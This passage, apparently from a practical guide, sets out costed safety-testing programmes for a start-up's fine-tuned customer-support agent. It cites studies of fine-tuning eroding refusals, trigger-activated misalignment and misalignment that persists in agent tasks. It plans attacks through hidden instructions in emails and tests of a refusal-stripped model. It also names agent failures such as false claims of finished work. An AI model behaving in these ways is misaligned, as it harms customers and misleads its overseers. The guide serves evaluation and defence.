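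Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on an ordinary public dataset of helpful answers. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from under 1% to about 16%.

The start-up hasn't deliberately chosen harmful examples, but its old transcripts may show staff promising refunds that never came or pushing customers into upgrades they didn't need. It is uncertain whether a few hundred such conversations among 20,000 would cause broad misbehaviour. Checking is cheap because the published rates are high enough to detect with a small sample. If 6% of answers are misaligned, 50 independent answers have a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

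A check in the wrong format can miss the problem, though. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. They also found more misalignment when questions asked for answers in the format of the training data. The start-up should therefore ask its open-ended questions both on their own and inside the agent's usual instructions. It should also test the agent on tasks that use tools. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that safety training on chat made a misaligned model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks.

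### Using general ability to skip hazard tests

Some hazard tests are unnecessary for a model that is much weaker than one already known to be safe. The developer can check this in three steps:

1. Find a reference model that evaluators have tested in full for the hazard and judged not to be dangerous.
2. Run two or three general benchmarks on both models, with the same settings.
3. Skip the expensive tests for that hazard if the new model scores at least ten points lower on every benchmark.

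The choice of ten points is a judgement. With 400 questions and scores near 60%, chance alone can shift the difference between two models by about seven points, so a smaller gap would be weak evidence that the models differ.

The evidence for such a gate is indirect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on capability benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that high scores on many safety benchmarks mostly reflect general ability and scale. A generally weak model will therefore usually be weak at hazardous tasks too. But neither finding shows how often such a gate would clear a dangerous model.

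The EU already uses a cruder gate. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. The European code of practice is closer to the gate described here. It waives outside evaluation for a model that scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks than a model already assessed as safe, as long as nothing else suggests a greater risk.

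The gate fails for specialised models because their general ability can be a poor guide to their dangerous abilities. A model trained on genetic sequences may be unable to hold a conversation but still be useful for designing a virus, and a small model fine-tuned on exploits may hack far better than its general scores suggest. Conversely, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had ordinary general ability but almost no knowledge of dangerous biology.

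A gate based on general ability also fails for harms that need little ability. Puri cites a study in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted fraud emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a popular ranking. In another study, people recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, although some of the speech came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. Developers therefore need to test for fraud regardless of a model's general ability. They also need to test alignment, since even a weak agent can send a customer's address to the wrong person.

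Reference models are also becoming scarce. A model that evaluators have cleared in biology is now likely to be old, and as small models improve, fewer of them will score ten points below it.

The start-up's 30-billion-parameter model probably fails the gate for biology. The start-up still has a reason to put biology low on its list, because anyone can already download the base model. A would-be attacker gains nothing from a parcel-tracking agent that the free original doesn't offer. This argument holds only if the start-up's training adds no hazardous knowledge, which the WMDP comparison checks. If it holds, the start-up's money would do more good elsewhere, though the base model may still be unsafe.

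### Put the cheap, likely failures first

When a test reveals a fault and the developer retrains the model, earlier test results no longer fully apply. The developer can therefore save money by finding faults before buying the expensive tests. To keep the expected cost low, it can divide each test's chance of finding a fault that forces retraining by the test's cost, and run the tests with the highest ratios first.

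Suppose a $28 set of prompts has a 30% chance of finding such a fault, and a $2,400 security specialist has a 40% chance. The expected cost up to the first fault is $28 + 0.7 × $2,400 = $1,708 if the prompts come first, and $2,400 + 0.6 × $28 = $2,417 if the specialist comes first.

For the start-up, this gives the following order:

1. Write down what the agent can do, who could misuse it and which results would stop the release.
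2. Collect the base model's published results.
3. Run the same question sets on the base model and the fine-tuned version.
4. Test the agent on customer conversations, with working copies of its tools.
5. Attack it, first with another model and then with a person.
6. Test remaining hazards that the gate doesn't excuse.

The three programmes below are this reference's proposal, not an established standard. Their cost estimates use the earlier formula with Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices for every model, although a 30-billion-parameter model usually costs less to run. At those prices, a ten-step customer conversation costs about 23 cents, including grading. The estimates count ordinary staff time at $25 an hour, an engineer's at $100 and a specialist's at $150.

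### A programme for $1,000

| Test | Items and repeats | Cost | What a clean result permits the start-up to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, over-refusing, truthfulness, flattery | 800 prompts, once on each version | $28 | Fine-tuning caused no large change |
| Broad misbehaviour | 50 open-ended questions, ten times on each version | $17 | Fewer than 6% of similar questions get a misaligned answer within ten tries |
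| Hazardous knowledge | 3,668 WMDP questions, once on each version | $78 | Fine-tuning added no noticeable knowledge |
| Customer conversations | 300 that the start-up kept out of training, once | $69 | Depends on the human check |
| Copy of the order system | 8 hours | $200 | – |
| Human check | 100 random customer transcripts and the 100 transcripts of any kind that the judge rated worst | $417 | Fewer than 3% of ordinary conversations contain a serious failure |
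| Reserve | Crashes and repeated tests | $191 | – |

A serious failure means a refund to the wrong person, a leak of another customer's data, a false promise, or a claim by the agent to have done something it never did. The 3% comes from applying the rule of three to only the 100 random transcripts that a person read, so it doesn't depend on the judge model. The start-up shouldn't count all 300 conversations and claim 1% unless it knows how many failures the judge misses.

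People and set-up cost more than three times as much as tokens. Testing each retrained version requires another $192 of tokens and some more reading, but no new order system.

This programme can't support any claim about determined attackers. Its customers were also writing to human staff, and they may treat a machine differently.

### A programme for $10,000

With ten times the money, the start-up can also test the agent against deliberate attacks. A customer might pretend to be someone else or hide instructions in an email that the agent reads.

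| Test | Items and repeats | Cost | What a clean result permits the start-up to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question sets above | Three times on each version | $369 | Fine-tuning caused no moderate change |
| Customer conversations | 3,000, once | $690 | Depends on the human check |
| Attacks | 100 scenarios, ten times each; 50 hours to write them | $1,680 | Fewer than 3% of similar attacks succeed within ten tries |
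| Automated audit | 170 seeds on each version | $600 | No new behaviour that these seeds provoke |
| Hacking | 40 Cybench tasks, five times; ten tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens | $740 | The agent could do limited damage if someone hijacked it |
| Copy of the order system, planted failures | 40 hours | $1,000 | – |
| Human check | 300 random customer transcripts and 400 that the judge flagged or that come from attacks and audits | $1,458 | Fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations contain a serious failure |
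| Security specialist | 16 hours | $2,400 | One specialist found nothing in two days |
| Reserve | | $1,063 | – |

The start-up can also use the other 2,700 conversations if it tests the judge with planted failures. It edits 50 transcripts so that each contains a known failure and mixes them in. If the judge catches 45, it probably catches at least 78% of failures like these. If it then finds no real failures in all 3,000 conversations, that is equivalent to about 2,340 clean trials, which puts the failure rate below roughly 0.13%. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so I would report the 1% as the main result and the 0.13% as an estimate.

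The 3% also applies only to attacks like those in the test scenarios. The specialist looks for other kinds of attack but can't give a percentage for them.

### A programme for $100,000

If the start-up now wants to publish its model's weights so that shops can run the agent themselves, its tests also have to cover altered copies of the model.

| Test | Items and repeats | Cost | What a clean result permits the start-up to claim |
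|---|---|---|---|
| The $10,000 programme without its reserve | | $8,937 | As above |
| More customer conversations | 30,000, once | $6,900 | Depends on the human check |
| Human check | 3,000 random transcripts, 250 hours | $6,250 | Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations contain a serious failure |
| More attacks | 300 new scenarios, ten times each | $5,040 | Fewer than 1% of similar attacks succeed within ten tries |
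| A version without refusals | 40 hours of engineering | $4,000 | Hazard results also cover users who remove the refusals |
| Hacking with that version | Four tasks close to the threat, 250 attempts each with up to 50 million tokens | $10,000 | Each unsolved task would probably cost an attacker over $800 per success |
| Realistic audits | 100 | $3,400 | No misbehaviour in situations that are harder to recognise as tests |
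| Specialists in biology, hacking and fraud | 40 hours each | $18,000 | Three specialists found no serious help in a week |
| Independent evaluator | 100 hours | $15,000 | Someone else repeated the main results |
| Other engineering | 100 hours | $10,000 | – |
| Reserve | | $12,473 | – |

If the start-up kept the weights private, it would do better to spend the biologist's $6,000 on more security testing. If it doesn't have 30,000 spare conversations, it could release the agent to a few shops first, with staff watching, and collect more.

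The audit rules that the Illinois General Assembly wrote for large developers also make good terms for a small developer's contract with an independent evaluator. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the evaluator's payment can't depend on the result.

Even after completing this programme, a developer can't claim that the model is unable to help someone make a biological weapon. The much more expensive laboratory trial with novices couldn't settle that question either.

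### When to stop, call an expert or delay

The start-up should choose its response to each result before testing starts, when nobody has a launch date to protect.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Every planned test is clean | Stop testing and release to the planned customers |
| One serious failure in the customer conversations | Fix it, then test again on new conversations |
| Misaligned answers that the base model didn't give | Delay, check the training data and retrain |
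| Hazardous knowledge rises by two points or more, or the agent solves a hacking task that the base model can't | Ask an outside expert |
| An attacker gets another customer's data | Delay until the agent can reach only the current customer's records |
| Failures that all involve one tool | Release without that tool, or have a person approve each use |
| Strong hazardous ability once the refusals are gone | Keep the weights private and ask an outside expert |
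| The money runs out early | Call the result inconclusive and release to fewer users |

After a fix, the start-up needs new test items, because a model retrained on the conversation it failed will probably pass that conversation next time even if it has learned nothing general.

Narrowing a release can cost less than further testing. After the $1,000 programme, the start-up knows only that serious failures probably affect fewer than 3% of conversations. With 10,000 conversations a month and refunds of up to $50, wrongful refunds could cost up to $15,000 a month. If the agent proposes 500 refunds a month and a person takes two minutes to approve each one, the approvals cost about $417 a month and remove most of that risk. Leaks and false promises need separate limits, such as letting the agent access only one customer's records at a time and giving it fixed wording for the refund policy.

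The start-up should spend the $2,400 on an outside expert only if the expert's findings could change whether it releases the agent.

### What to report

A short report can be honest if it covers the tests the developer skipped as well as those it ran. California requires large frontier developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role outsiders played. A small developer can use the same headings and add how much effort it put into testing, how uncertain its results are and which harms it didn't examine. California's redaction rule is also worth copying. It requires developers that remove sensitive details to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years.

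Effort means the number of attempts, the token limit, the scaffold, the hours of human reading and whether anyone tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Uncertainty means an upper limit on the failure rate, such as "below 3%" instead of "no failures found", and what is known about the judge's mistakes.

Developers can easily forget the harms they haven't examined. Prandi and colleagues list the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies in the European code of practice, and one remedy is to mark each as tested or untested. The start-up would find several it hadn't considered, such as colluding with other AI systems. Prandi and colleagues also describe a third category in the code, the ways a model's setting makes harm possible. For this agent, that includes its access to addresses and its ability to issue refunds.

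After the $1,000 programme, the start-up could publish something like this:

> We fine-tuned a downloadable 30-billion-parameter model on support conversations. In November 2026 we ran it once on each of 300 English conversations kept out of training, with copies of its real tools. A person read 100 of the resulting conversations, chosen at random, and found no serious failures, so the rate of serious failures in ordinary use is probably below 3%. Fine-tuning did not noticeably change the model's refusals or hazardous knowledge. We did not hire outside experts, run long hacking tasks or test a version without refusals. We skipped further biology tests because the base model is already public, and we do not claim that our model is safe in that field. A person approves every refund. We have not tested deliberate attacks, other languages, customers in distress, or interactions with other companies'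 agents.
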